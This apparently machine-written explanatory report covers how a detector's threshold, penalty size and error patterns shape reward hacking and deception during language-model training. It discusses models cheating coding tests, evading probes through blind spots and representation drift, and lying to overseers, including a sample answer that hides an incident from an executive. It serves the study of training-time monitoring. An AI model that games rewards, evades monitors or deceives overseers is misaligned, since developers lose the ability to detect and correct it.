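# How the sensitivity of a detector used in training shapes what a model learns

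## How a detector's threshold enters training

Developers sometimes train language models using a detector, a classifier that reads the model's answers and flags those that look like lies, cheating or other unwanted behaviour. The flags change what the training rewards. Every such detector has a threshold, which sets how suspicious an answer must look before the detector flags it. Lowering the threshold catches more bad answers but causes more false alarms. The threshold also affects whether the model learns to stop the unwanted behaviour or to produce versions of it that the detector misses.

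In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on programming problems. An answer earned 3.0 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for containing code that compiles. The environment also had a loophole that let a wrong program register as passing and earn the full 3.5 points. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Without a detector, the model learned to cheat in every run on the standard problem set.

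Wong and colleagues then added detectors. One was a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes while processing text) and returns a score between 0 and 1. Another was a judge, a second language model that grades the answer for signs of cheating.

### Scores, thresholds and the two error rates

Someone picks a threshold, and the detector flags every answer that scores above it. The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall or sensitivity) is the share of unwanted answers that the detector flags. Unwanted answers that it doesn't flag are called misses. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable answers that it flags.

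Wong and colleagues used the same probe at three thresholds. The table shows the rates they measured as counts for 1,000 cheating answers and 1,000 acceptable ones.

| Threshold | Cheating answers flagged | Cheating answers missed | Acceptable answers flagged | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 130 | 870 | 8 | 0.13 | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| 0.48 | 510 | 490 | 96 | 0.51 | 0.096 | 0.41 |
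| 0.29 | 880 | 120 | 397 | 0.88 | 0.397 | 0.48 |

Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. A detector that guessed at random would trace the straight diagonal between them. The three rows of the table are points on one curve, and changing the threshold only moves the detector along it.

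A better detector has a higher curve. The usual summary is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that the detector scores a random cheating answer above a random acceptable one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe in the table has an AUC of 0.84 in all three rows, since AUC does not depend on the threshold. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on examples of this particular cheat, which reached an AUC of 0.983. It caught 92 percent of cheating answers at a false positive rate of roughly 5 percent, calculated from its published accuracy and precision. At the same false positive rate, the probe in the table catches at most about half.

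"A more sensitive detector" can mean either the same detector with a lower threshold or a detector that separates the two kinds of answer better. Lowering the threshold always adds false alarms, but using a better detector may not. With a very good detector, lowering the threshold also adds far fewer false alarms for the same gain in sensitivity. The lie detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), built from a model's activations, had an AUC of 0.993 and a TPR of around 91 percent at a false positive rate of only 1 percent.

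The last column of the table is Youden's J, defined as TPR minus FPR. It measures how well a detector separates bad answers from good ones at a given threshold, and on the ROC plot it is the vertical distance between the detector's point and the diagonal. J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one. Unlike AUC, J depends on the threshold, and here it rises from 0.12 to 0.48 as the threshold falls.

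Wong and colleagues label their three thresholds "1%", "5%" and "10%" after the false positive rates they aimed for, but they calibrated them on general deception datasets unrelated to programming. The "10%" threshold flagged nearly 40 percent of acceptable coding answers. A false positive rate is specific to the data it was measured on, and training keeps changing the data because the model's answers change.

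Papers on verifiers (programs or models that check whether an answer is correct) count an answer as "positive" when the verifier accepts it. Their "false positive" is therefore a wrong answer that earns reward, which is a miss in this report's terms, and their "false negative" is a false alarm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical analysis of training with unreliable checkers, both use the terms this way. Their true negative rate is likewise the TPR in detector papers, so when Gupta and Joshi report a checker whose true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model it graded grew stronger, they are describing a fall in TPR.

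Youden's J survives the swap. On the verifier side it is the share of good answers accepted minus the share of bad answers accepted, and

(1 − FPR) − (1 − TPR) = TPR − FPR.

For the middle row of the table, the verifier's version is 0.904 − 0.490 and the detector's version is 0.510 − 0.096, and both equal 0.414.

### Where the flag acts

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training. Each training step samples rollouts, scores them, and adjusts the model to make the better-scoring ones more likely.

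The method in most of the experiments is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and judges each against the others. The advantage of a rollout, the number that decides how hard the update pushes its probability up or down, is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

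The update depends only on how each response's reward compares with those of the other responses in its group. If every response receives the same reward, the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing.

Nearly all of these set-ups also include a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The weaker the penalty, the further the policy can move from the reference model to increase its reward.

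In the coding experiment, a flag under the standard setting subtracted 3.0 points from the reward, as much as a correct solution added. In an invented group of four rollouts, one is an honest correct program, one is an honest wrong program that compiles, and two are cheating programs, of which the probe flags one. The correct program and the missed cheat each get a reward of 3.5, while the wrong program and the caught cheat each get 0.5. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the first two have an advantage of +1 and the other two −1, and the update reinforces the missed cheat as strongly as the honest correct program.

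At a lower threshold, the probe flags both cheats. The honest solution's advantage rises to about +1.7, and each of the other three rollouts gets about −0.6. At a still lower threshold, the probe also flags the honest solution but still passes the wrong program, so every reward equals 0.5 and the model learns nothing from the group. The real groups had sixteen rollouts, so identical rewards across a whole group would be rarer. Wong and colleagues also tried a penalty proportional to the probe's score, which removes the threshold and penalizes almost every answer to some degree.

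**The flag as a filter on the data.** The developer can leave flagged rollouts out of the update, which Wong and colleagues call screening. In the example, this removes the caught cheat before the mean is calculated, and the three remaining rollouts get advantages of about +0.7 for the correct program, −1.4 for the wrong one and +0.7 for the missed cheat. The reward therefore neither encourages nor discourages the caught cheat, though the KL penalty still applies to it. The missed cheat is still reinforced, slightly less than it would be under a penalty.

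Many qualities of a response have no test suite, so developers collect pairs of responses, have labellers mark the better one in each, and train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model's output is then the reward in reinforcement learning. A detector can influence the preference labels, well before the policy starts to train. In the scheme that Cundy and Gleave studied, each pair contains a truthful and a deceptive response. If the detector flags the lie, a careful and expensive labeller reviews the pair and will mostly choose the truthful response. If the detector misses it, a cheaper labeller decides and tends to prefer the lie.

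Unlike in the coding case, a missed lie here becomes a label that helps teach the reward model that lies of this kind are good answers. The policy is trained against this reward model, which only approximates the detector's errors. How closely it does so depends on how many misses the data contain. With a TPR of 99 percent, the reward model has few examples from which to learn what an undetected lie looks like.

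Preference labels can also train a policy without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one. Its loss function includes the reference model, so the KL constraint is implicit, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. The main difference from GRPO is that DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and samples nothing from the policy. At every GRPO step, the policy can produce a new kind of lie, receive a high reward for it and learn to produce more like it, which can't happen in DPO.

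### What training can produce

Cundy and Gleave sort a trained model's responses into truths, lies that the detector catches and lies that it does not. The coding experiment adds an outcome that their classification has no place for, which makes four:

- The behaviour stops, and the model does the task honestly.
- The behaviour continues and the detector goes on flagging it. The model has learned to cheat in spite of the penalties, usually because these are too small or too rare to outweigh the gain.
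- The behaviour continues and the detector seldom flags it. This is evasion.
- The model stops doing the task. Its answers neither cheat nor make a real attempt at the problem.

Wong and colleagues call the last of these degeneration. They count a run as degenerate when it shows no cheating but the model's share of correct answers has fallen below half its level before training. Only 12 of 670 runs were degenerate, and most of those involved a detector. Once most answers in a group are penalized, an empty answer that isn't flagged scores higher than an honest wrong answer that is. Their headline figure, the percentage of runs that reward hack, includes the degenerate runs, so a high value does not always mean the model was cheating.

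These outcomes can't be distinguished from the detector's readings alone, because few flags could mean that the model is honest, that it is evading the detector or that it has given up. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained a model on another coding task with a loophole, and three of their runs differed only in the random seed. All three ended with a median detector score of zero, but the share of answers that cheated was 9, 13 and 93 percent. Distinguishing the runs required a separate check on behaviour, which here was a set of held-out tests that played no part in the reward. Cundy and Gleave used GPT-4o, a language model, to decide which responses were deceptive, and it agreed with human labels 91 percent of the time.

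Evasion comes in two forms, which call for different remedies. In semantic evasion, the model exploits blind spots that the detector had from the start. Some cheating answers always scored low, so they avoided the penalty, and training made answers like them more common. The detector still gives any particular text the same score, but the mix of texts it sees has changed. Any detector with systematic gaps is open to this, whether it reads words or activations.

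Representation evasion is possible only against a detector that reads the activations of the model in training. Each update changes the network that produces those activations, so the same text can score lower than before. Researchers measure this as representation drift. They run an answer through the original model and the trained one, apply the probe to both sets of activations, and subtract the original's score from the trained model's. A clearly negative difference means that the probe scores the same text lower on the trained model's activations. In the coding runs with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and drift began after cheating had become the dominant behaviour.

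Wong and colleagues regard drift as the more worrying of the two, because it may also disrupt other tools that read a model's internals and may not show in the model's answers. A developer can rule it out by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, though this means keeping a second network in memory. Cundy and Gleave's detector effectively works this way because it does its labelling before the policy begins to change, so any evasion their policies learned must be in the wording. Lowering the threshold closes some of the blind spots that exist at the outset, but a drifting model can get past the lower threshold by pushing its score down a little further.

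## Four views on how sensitive the detector should be

Researchers disagree about whether and how to use detectors in training, and four views come up repeatedly. The first is to make the detector sensitive and accept the false alarms. The second is to make it precise, so that it seldom flags a good answer. The third is that the threshold matters less than whether the misses follow a pattern that the policy can learn. The fourth is to keep the detector out of training, so that it stays usable as an independent check. Several writers hold more than one of these views.

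### Set it sensitive and accept false alarms

When a detector is used on a finished model, a miss lets one bad answer through. During training, each miss leads to more, because the model is rewarded for the bad answer and learns to give others like it. Advocates of a sensitive setting think false alarms have no comparable effect.

Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that their labelling scheme doesn't remove the incentive to lie. The highest-scoring policy is still deceptive if the detector misses its lies and the cheap labeller likes them. The labeller often has reason to like them. As Cundy explains in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk on the same work, a deceptive model can claim to have solved problems it can't solve, and an honest model can't make that claim. Cundy and Gleave therefore advise a TPR above 90 percent on the relevant kind of data, so that very few lies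 get past the detector. A false alarm does less damage in their scheme, because it leads to a careful review and the label is usually correct.

Wong and colleagues give similar advice for a detector that triggers a penalty in the reward, even though no careful labeller checks its output. They recommend a setting with high recall and a high false positive rate, arguing that the detector has to intervene often enough that cheating brings no more reward than honest work. The required frequency depends on the size of the penalty and the reward for honest work.

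People who build verifiers make the same argument in different terms. In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a critic that decides whether an AI agent has completed a task on a phone or computer. Here, recall is the share of successful attempts that the critic accepts, and precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded. They consider wrongly accepted attempts particularly harmful because these reinforce incorrect behaviour. Once recall is high, they argue, giving up a little of it for more precision improves the training signal. In detector terms, that means tolerating somewhat more false alarms in return for fewer misses. This argument applies when false alarms are already rare, so it doesn't support flagging half of the good answers.

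### Set it precise

One objection to all this is the cost of review. Cundy estimates that checking a coding agent's full transcript for deception could cost thousands of dollars, and each false alarm means spending that money on an honest answer. When bad answers are rare, most of the money can go to reviewing false alarms. If 10 answers in 1,000 are bad, a detector with a false positive rate of 5 percent raises about 50 false alarms and at most 10 true ones. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) applied Cundy and Gleave's scheme to much larger models. They point out that the detector is meant to save on careful labelling, a saving that disappears if it flags a large share of truthful answers.

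Hollinsworth and colleagues also consider rejecting flagged answers without review, which saves the developer the cost of checking them. But then each false alarm becomes a wrong label that trains the reward model to treat a truthful answer as bad.

False alarms can also harm the policy directly. GRPO gives one reward to a whole answer, so a penalty on a good program makes every part of it less likely, including the parts that made it correct. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier post on the coding task that Wong and colleagues use, describes this as blaming innocent parts of the solution. Dropping flagged answers instead of penalizing them avoids this problem but leaves fewer answers in each update. If the detector throws out many good answers, the few cheats it misses make up a larger share of what remains, so each one counts for more, and cheating can take over within a few steps.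 I find this the most awkward point for advocates of a sensitive setting.

The last worry is that training with a detector pushes the policy to evade it. The policy learns about the detector, as well as the task, from every flag. Wong and colleagues warn that if the detector's penalty becomes the largest part of the reward, the policy may mainly learn to evade the detector. False alarms add to this pressure, because even an honest policy can then gain reward by changing its answers until the detector's score drops.

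Concerns like these lie behind a common habit, which is to fix the false positive rate at a few percent and take whatever TPR results. Wong and colleagues aim for 5 percent by default. So does *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests a probe that looks for leaks in an AI agent's actions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), also about monitoring agents, writes the rule out:

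choose the threshold t that maximizes TPR(t), subject to FPR(t) ≤ α,

where α is the false-alarm budget. Needless reviews and blocked actions motivate the budget, although the paper doesn't measure what they cost. The rule suits a monitor that watches agents at work. It has no term for what a miss does to the next training update, because in that setting there isn't one. The same paper offers an alternative that would carry over more easily: give each catch a benefit and each false alarm a cost, and maximize the difference. A developer who thinks that misses multiply could then enter a high benefit for catching them.

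### Look at the pattern of the misses

Both of those positions treat the TPR as something the developer sets. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) question that in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. Among answers that are equally right or wrong, random errors occur regardless of the prompt and the wording, while systematic errors depend on them. The rates of random errors stay the same throughout training, but systematic errors can become more or less common as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them.

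Suppose two detectors each catch 90 of 100 cheating answers. One misses ten at random, so no way of cheating is safer than any other and the TPR stays at 90 percent whatever the policy does. The other always misses one kind of cheat, which makes up a tenth of the cheating at the start. If the policy shifts to that kind, the TPR falls towards zero even though the threshold hasn't changed. Lowering the threshold helps only if these cheats score higher than most good answers. If they score about the same, the detector can't catch them without flagging the good answers too.

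On this view, the error rates that a developer measures before training are a poor guide to how training will end. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) conclude that a fairly inaccurate verifier can still train a model well, but agree that overall error rates alone don't describe what the model learns from. They add that their controlled errors don't include lasting blind spots. Wong and colleagues likewise advise developers to choose judges for robustness and uncorrelated errors, not accuracy alone. This view implies that developers should spend less time tuning the threshold and more time finding out what the detector misses.

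### Keep it out of training

In machine learning, a test set is data kept out of training so that a good score on it is meaningful. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, describes the hope of similarly reserving interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, for auditing. Nanda disputes that this should rule out research on training with interpretability tools. A commenter replied that the important thing is to keep a detector out of training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's internals for problems, but one who trains on the internals and then sees no problems there may only have taught the model to hide them.

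*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* states the worry more generally. A scheming model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Training might produce an aligned model, a schemer that the monitor catches, or a schemer that it misses. Penalizing what the monitor catches removes the second outcome and, by default, makes the other two more likely. The post therefore advises against such training unless there is good reason to think it favours aligned models strongly enough.

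Keeping the detector out of training also makes it much easier to choose a threshold. An auditor can lower the threshold, look at the extra flags and raise it again, because no policy is learning from them.

### Where the views are compatible

A better detector greatly reduces the trade-off between sensitivity and precision. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that a good detector makes a high TPR practical, and they advise developers to train the detector on varied data that resemble the data the model will train on. When such data are unavailable, developers again face a hard choice between sensitivity and precision.

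The threshold also determines only how many answers the detector flags. What happens to flagged answers is a separate decision, so Wong and colleagues can support parts of three positions. They want a sensitive detector, they worry about too much pressure, and for probes they recommend dropping flagged answers instead of penalizing them. Some tension remains, because lowering the threshold leads to more penalties when the penalty size is fixed. They count this as one way to increase the pressure.

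Cundy and Gleave recommend a high TPR, but they acknowledge that costs push developers towards a low FPR and concede that optimizing against a monitor generally seems unwise. They suggest keeping additional monitoring out of training, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector used for labelling. That requires a second detector that is reliable and doesn't share the first one's blind spots. A developer with only one good detector can't both use it for labelling and keep it out of training.

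### The cruxes

Six questions decide most of what remains in dispute.

- At what TPR does the unwanted behaviour stop paying? If a moderate rate is enough, a lower threshold buys little except false alarms. If the rate has to be very high, the usual budget of a few percent may leave the behaviour profitable.
- Does stronger pressure teach evasion? More frequent or heavier penalties might end the behaviour before the policy finds a way around the detector, or they might make finding one more worthwhile.
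- What do false alarms do to the policy? Slower learning is a price that many developers would pay. A model that stops attempting the task is another matter.
- Are the misses random, and do they stay random once the policy starts to change? A developer can measure a detector's error rate on a fixed set of answers, but blind spots may show up only when a policy has a reason to produce the answers that fall into them.
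- Is dropping flagged answers safer than penalizing them? Dropping them puts less pressure on the policy to lower its score. It also does less to discourage the behaviour.
- What does a developer lose by training on the only good detector? *Should you train against the monitor?* ties the answer to where safety comes from. The loss is large if the developer depends on being able to monitor the model, and small if monitoring no longer provides any safety, for instance because people have already handed the decisions over to AI systems.

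## When the penalised behaviour stops paying

A penalty for flagged answers should give cheating a lower average reward than honest work. Whether it does depends on the detector's two error rates, the size of the penalty and how often honest work succeeds. For the coding task, Wong and colleagues published enough reward values to calculate the break-even point. They give one numerical example but no general rule, so the rule below is this report's own calculation.

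### The break-even rule

The rewards are as before, 0.5 for compiling and 3.0 for passing the tests, and a flag costs 3.0 times a weight w, which is 1 in the standard setting. To keep the sums simple, assume that every answer compiles and every cheat gets past the tests. A cheating answer then collects 3.5 and pays the penalty if the detector catches it. An honest answer collects 0.5, plus another 3.0 if it is correct, which happens with probability s. It pays the penalty if the detector raises a false alarm. The average rewards are

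cheating: 3.5 − 3w × TPR

honest work: 0.5 + 3s − 3w × FPR.

Cheating earns less when 3w × (TPR − FPR) is greater than 3 × (1 − s). Since TPR − FPR is Youden's J, this means

J > (1 − s) / w.

Cheating always passes the tests and honest work passes them a fraction s of the time, so the penalty has to cancel an advantage of 1 − s for cheating. Only the difference between the flag rates for cheating and honest answers matters, because penalties that fall equally often on both reduce their average rewards equally.

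The paper's example is a simulated detector that misclassifies a random 10 percent of answers, so its TPR is 0.9 and its FPR is 0.1. By the time cheating starts to rise quickly, the model solves about 35 percent of the problems honestly. Wong and colleagues put the average reward at 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. The formulas give the same values, with 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 for cheating and 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25 for an honest attempt. The detector's J is 0.8, above the required 0.65.

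At the start of training, though, the model solves only about 20 percent of the problems, which raises the required J to 0.8. With the same detector, cheating and honest work then both earn a reward of 0.8. Doubling the penalty halves the required J to 0.4, and with this detector cheating would then earn −1.9 and honest work 0.5.

| Honest solve rate | Required J, w = 0.5 | Required J, w = 1 | Required J, w = 2 |
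|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 0.49 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

J can't exceed 1, so at half weight no detector is good enough for any solve rate in the table. Even with a perfect detector, cheating would earn 2.0 points against 1.1 for honest work at a solve rate of 0.2. This fits Wong and colleagues' observation that low-weight penalties did nothing to stop the cheating. The model cheated and incurred the penalty, without needing to evade the detector.

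### Sensitivity, penalty size and difficulty

Under this rule, with a false positive rate of 5 percent and the standard penalty, the TPR in this task has to exceed 85 percent when the model solves 20 percent of the problems, and 70 percent when it solves 35 percent. Doubling the penalty lowers the first threshold to 45 percent. A recommended TPR therefore means little without the penalty and solve rate it assumes.

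Lowering the threshold helps only while the TPR rises faster than the FPR. For the probe in the coding task, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.48 adds 0.29 to J, but lowering it further to 0.29 adds only 0.07. Once J peaks, each further reduction increases the average penalty on honest work more than the average penalty on cheating. If the peak is below the required J, no threshold is sufficient, and the developer needs a better detector, a larger penalty or easier problems. At a solve rate of 0.2 and the standard penalty, none of the probe's three thresholds reaches the required J of 0.8.

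The rule compares the average cheating answer with the average honest one, so it doesn't depend on the share of answers that cheat. That share does affect how much work it takes to review flags, so a developer who wants to limit that work and one who wants cheating to earn less reward than honesty could reasonably choose different thresholds for the same detector.

There is some direct evidence that penalty size matters. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in another coding set-up, larger flat penalties for detected hacks cut a Qwen2.5 model's hacking rate from 0.38 to 0.15 on one set of unfamiliar problems and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reanalysed coding runs from an earlier experiment with deception probes. In 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, programs passed a visible test over 30 percentage points more often than they passed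 all the tests, which suggests hacking. As the penalty increased, this fell to 46 of 86 runs, then 31 of 90, then 13 of 90.

A larger penalty has two drawbacks. First, a missed cheat scores 3w points more than a caught one, so doubling the penalty doubles what the policy gains by getting a cheat past the detector. Hochberg derives the same effect in a mathematical model of training, where a fine increases the advantage of concealed cheating over open cheating. Second, false alarms take more points away from honest work. At double weight and the probe's lowest threshold, cheating averages about −1.8 and honest work about −1.3 at a solve rate of 0.2. Honest work then scores higher than cheating, but an unflagged empty answer earns 0, which is more than either, so the policy may degenerate into giving empty answers.

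Problem difficulty matters because the tests reward correct honest work too. Wong and colleagues swapped in easier problems, raising the starting solve rate from 20 to 49 percent. Without any detector, the share of runs that ended in cheating fell from 100 to 60 percent, and cheating began about 70 steps later on average. The break-even rule doesn't predict the drop to 60 percent, because with no detector J is 0 and cheating brings more reward than honest work at any solve rate below 1. The gain from cheating does shrink, from 2.4 points to about 1.5. Doubling the length of training on the easy problems hardly changed the results, so the runs that stayed honest weren't just slower to start cheating. A policy may never act on the incentive the rule describes, for instance because it rarely discovers the cheat.

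An average solve rate also hides the problems where the incentive is strongest. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the s that matters belongs to the individual problem. If the model never solves a problem, the required J at the standard penalty is 1, and a perfect detector only makes cheating and honest failure equally rewarding. Hochberg reaches much the same conclusion. In that model, the developer withholds the reward from detected cheats. If cheating and hiding it cost the model little, deterring concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks takes near-certain detection. Adding a fine on top gives a condition of the same form as the break-even rule:

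fine × (detection rate − false positive rate) > what concealed cheating still earns.

In the worked example, the penalty must be more than 8.7 times the reward. Cheating can therefore persist on tasks the model predicts it is unlikely to solve, even when it returns to honest work on all others.

### When the verifier is the whole reward

The theory of noisy verifiers sets a much lower threshold. Rad and colleagues analyse training in which the only reward is a verifier's verdict on each answer, 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. They conclude that training eliminates incorrect answers whenever J is above 0 and makes them take over whenever J is below 0.

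Let p be the probability that the policy gives a bad answer to a certain prompt. In detector terms, the verifier accepts a share 1 − FPR of good answers and a share 1 − TPR of bad ones. The average reward in a large group is then

mean = (1 − FPR) − J × p.

GRPO subtracts this mean from every reward, which leaves, on average,

good answers: +J × p

bad answers: −J × (1 − p).

The two error rates have dropped out, except through J. The noise model in the survey by Gupta and Joshi makes the reason easier to see. Let the true reward be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. On average, the verifier pays

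(1 − TPR) + J × true reward.

The first term is the expected reward for a bad answer. It is the same for every answer in the group, so subtracting the group mean removes it and leaves the true reward multiplied by J. Gupta and Joshi note that this is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds another factor but can't change the sign. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) derive the same multiplier from the GRPO objective in *Noise-corrected GRPO*.

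Suppose half the answers in a large group are good. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, good answers get an average advantage of +0.8 and bad ones −0.8. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the advantages have the same signs but are a quarter of the size, at +0.2 and −0.2.

The last step turns advantages into a change in the policy. In the version with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad, Rad and colleagues get

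dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where t is training time, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The factor p × (1 − p) appears twice. It enters once because a group teaches little when nearly all its answers are of one kind, and again because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the model's underlying parameters change. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides whether bad answers become rarer or more common. At J = 0, the policy only drifts. A policy that never produces a good answer stays where it is, however good the verifier.

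The full model allows many kinds of good and bad answers. J still determines whether the total share of bad answers rises or falls. The most common kind of good answer tends to displace the other good kinds, while the bad answers spread out evenly across their kinds, which makes them slower to remove.

The break-even J is higher in the coding task because its tests reward cheating. In the model of Rad and colleagues, a bad answer is rewarded only when the verifier makes a mistake, so any verifier that accepts good answers more often than bad ones gives good answers the advantage. In the coding task, a cheat receives 3.0 from the tests whether or not the detector flags it, while an honest attempt receives that amount only some of the time, so the detector has to make up the difference. If honest work always succeeded, s would be 1, both kinds of answer would receive 3.5, and the break-even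 rule would become J > 0. A J of 0.4 is therefore enough when the verifier supplies the whole reward, but it is only half of what the standard penalty needs at a solve rate of 0.2.

### How the theory holds up

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They checked each program the model wrote with tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random to produce chosen error rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems.

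| J | Bad answers accepted (misses) | Good answers rejected (false alarms) | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change of direction when J crosses zero is clear. It is less clear whether noisy training would eventually catch up with clean training, as the theory predicts. A J of 0.5 should mean roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point, but the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues take no firm position on where they would have ended. A model can also collapse while J is positive. Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model that did so when researchers flipped the rewards on 30 percent of questions, which left J at 0.4.

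Natural errors can also behave as the theory predicts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied unit tests that accepted some wrong programs even though no one had added noise. The tests still separated right from wrong on average, so J was above 0 and the share of wrongly accepted programs should not have grown. It fell in one of three model families, as the theory predicts, and stayed flat in the other two, even in runs twice as long.

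The prediction that training eventually catches up also depends on having no KL penalty, and Rad and colleagues switched theirs off in their experiments. With a penalty, their equation settles at a share of bad answers between zero and the reference model's share, where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference model. A lower J weakens the pull of the reward and leaves more bad answers. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result: with a KL penalty, random errors lower the success rate at which training settles, so more steps can't make up the difference. In their experiments, according to Gupta and Joshi, random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model, though some of that may come from an unusual training set-up. Since most set-ups that use detectors include a KL penalty, it seems safer to assume that a weak detector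 affects the final result as well as the speed.

### Misses against false alarms

Two verifiers in the table have a J of 0.3. One accepted no bad answers but rejected 70 percent of good ones, while the other accepted 70 percent of bad answers but rejected no good ones. The first did better, at 16.0 percent compared with 14.6. Rad and colleagues conclude that accepting bad answers is often more damaging than rejecting good ones. That is an argument for favouring sensitivity when setting a detector's threshold, although a gap of 1.4 points in one experiment is not strong evidence.

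The paper's explanation for the gap predicts the opposite result. In its theory, bad answers die out faster late in training when the verifier never rejects a good answer, but that verifier did worse. The σ in the paper's equation offers a better explanation. At the start, about 87 percent of answers are bad. A verifier that accepts no bad answers but rejects many good ones then accepts only about 4 percent of all answers, so the rewards vary little, σ is small and J/σ is about 1.6. The verifier that rejects no good answers but accepts many bad ones accepts about 74 percent, and J/σ is about 0.7. These figures are for very large groups. With the paper's eight rollouts per group, the same calculation gives the verifier that accepts no bad answers an advantage of only about 25 percent, because most of its groups contain no accepted answer and provide no training signal.

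By the same equation, false alarms do more harm than misses when fewer than half the answers are bad. So the result may not carry over to a detector for cheating, because cheating is usually rare at first. In the break-even rule, a point of TPR and a point of FPR count the same.

### The assumption of random errors

The noise model assumes that errors are random given the true label, as the flipped verdicts were in Rad and colleagues' experiments. Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to change during training, and J then gives the direction at each moment.

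The break-even rule predicts how training ends only under the same assumption. With systematic errors, each kind of cheat has its own TPR, and cheating stops earning more reward than honest work only when the rule holds for the kind the detector catches least. If the detector flags that kind less often than it flags honest work, no penalty can remove cheating's advantage, and a larger penalty increases it.

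## Sensitivity sweeps with a lie detector in preference labelling

A break-even rule gives the point at which the average lie no longer gets more reward than an honest answer, but the lies a policy tells may not be average. An experiment by Cundy and Gleave shows how much this matters. They trained a new policy at each of several thresholds of a single lie detector, changing nothing else. They also set the reward for every kind of answer, so we can calculate that the break-even TPR was about one third. The policies trained with GRPO kept lying until the TPR was roughly three quarters.

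Cundy and Gleave call their labelling scheme Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). Cundy stresses in the talk that the detector only determines whether the careful or the cheap labeller reviews an answer and isn't part of the reward function.

### The data and the detector

To test the scheme, Cundy and Gleave needed many pairs of answers with a known lie in each, so they built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 conversations written by several commercial language models. Each conversation has a system prompt with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the assistant runs inside a smartphone app, and its log records that a fault led it to recommend unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened lately. The assistant reports the incident in the truthful answer, but in the deceptive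 one it denies the incident and mentions that usage is up 12 percent.

An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the facts in the conversation. Anyone who can see the system prompt can check this, which makes the data easy to label but also rather artificial.

The detector is a linear probe, fitted by logistic regression on the middle-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most of the training runs also used this open-weight model. Cundy and Gleave set aside 5 percent of the conversations for the detector, 2,925 to fit the probe and 325 to choose the threshold. They kept another 5 percent for the final evaluation and used the remaining 58,500 to train the policy.

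Depending on the threshold, the TPR ranges from about 35 percent, with almost no false positives, to 99.8 percent, with a false positive rate of 25 percent. The training runs cover less of this range because Cundy and Gleave had only 325 examples for choosing the threshold and couldn't set a TPR below 50 or 60 percent. Even the least sensitive detector in the sweep therefore catches about half of the lies.

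### From flags to labels

No people labelled the pairs. Cundy and Gleave simulated both labellers with fixed rewards:

- 2 for a lie that the detector misses
- 1 for a truthful answer
- −1 for a lie that the detector catches.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in preference learning, turns two rewards into the probability that a labeller picks one answer over the other:

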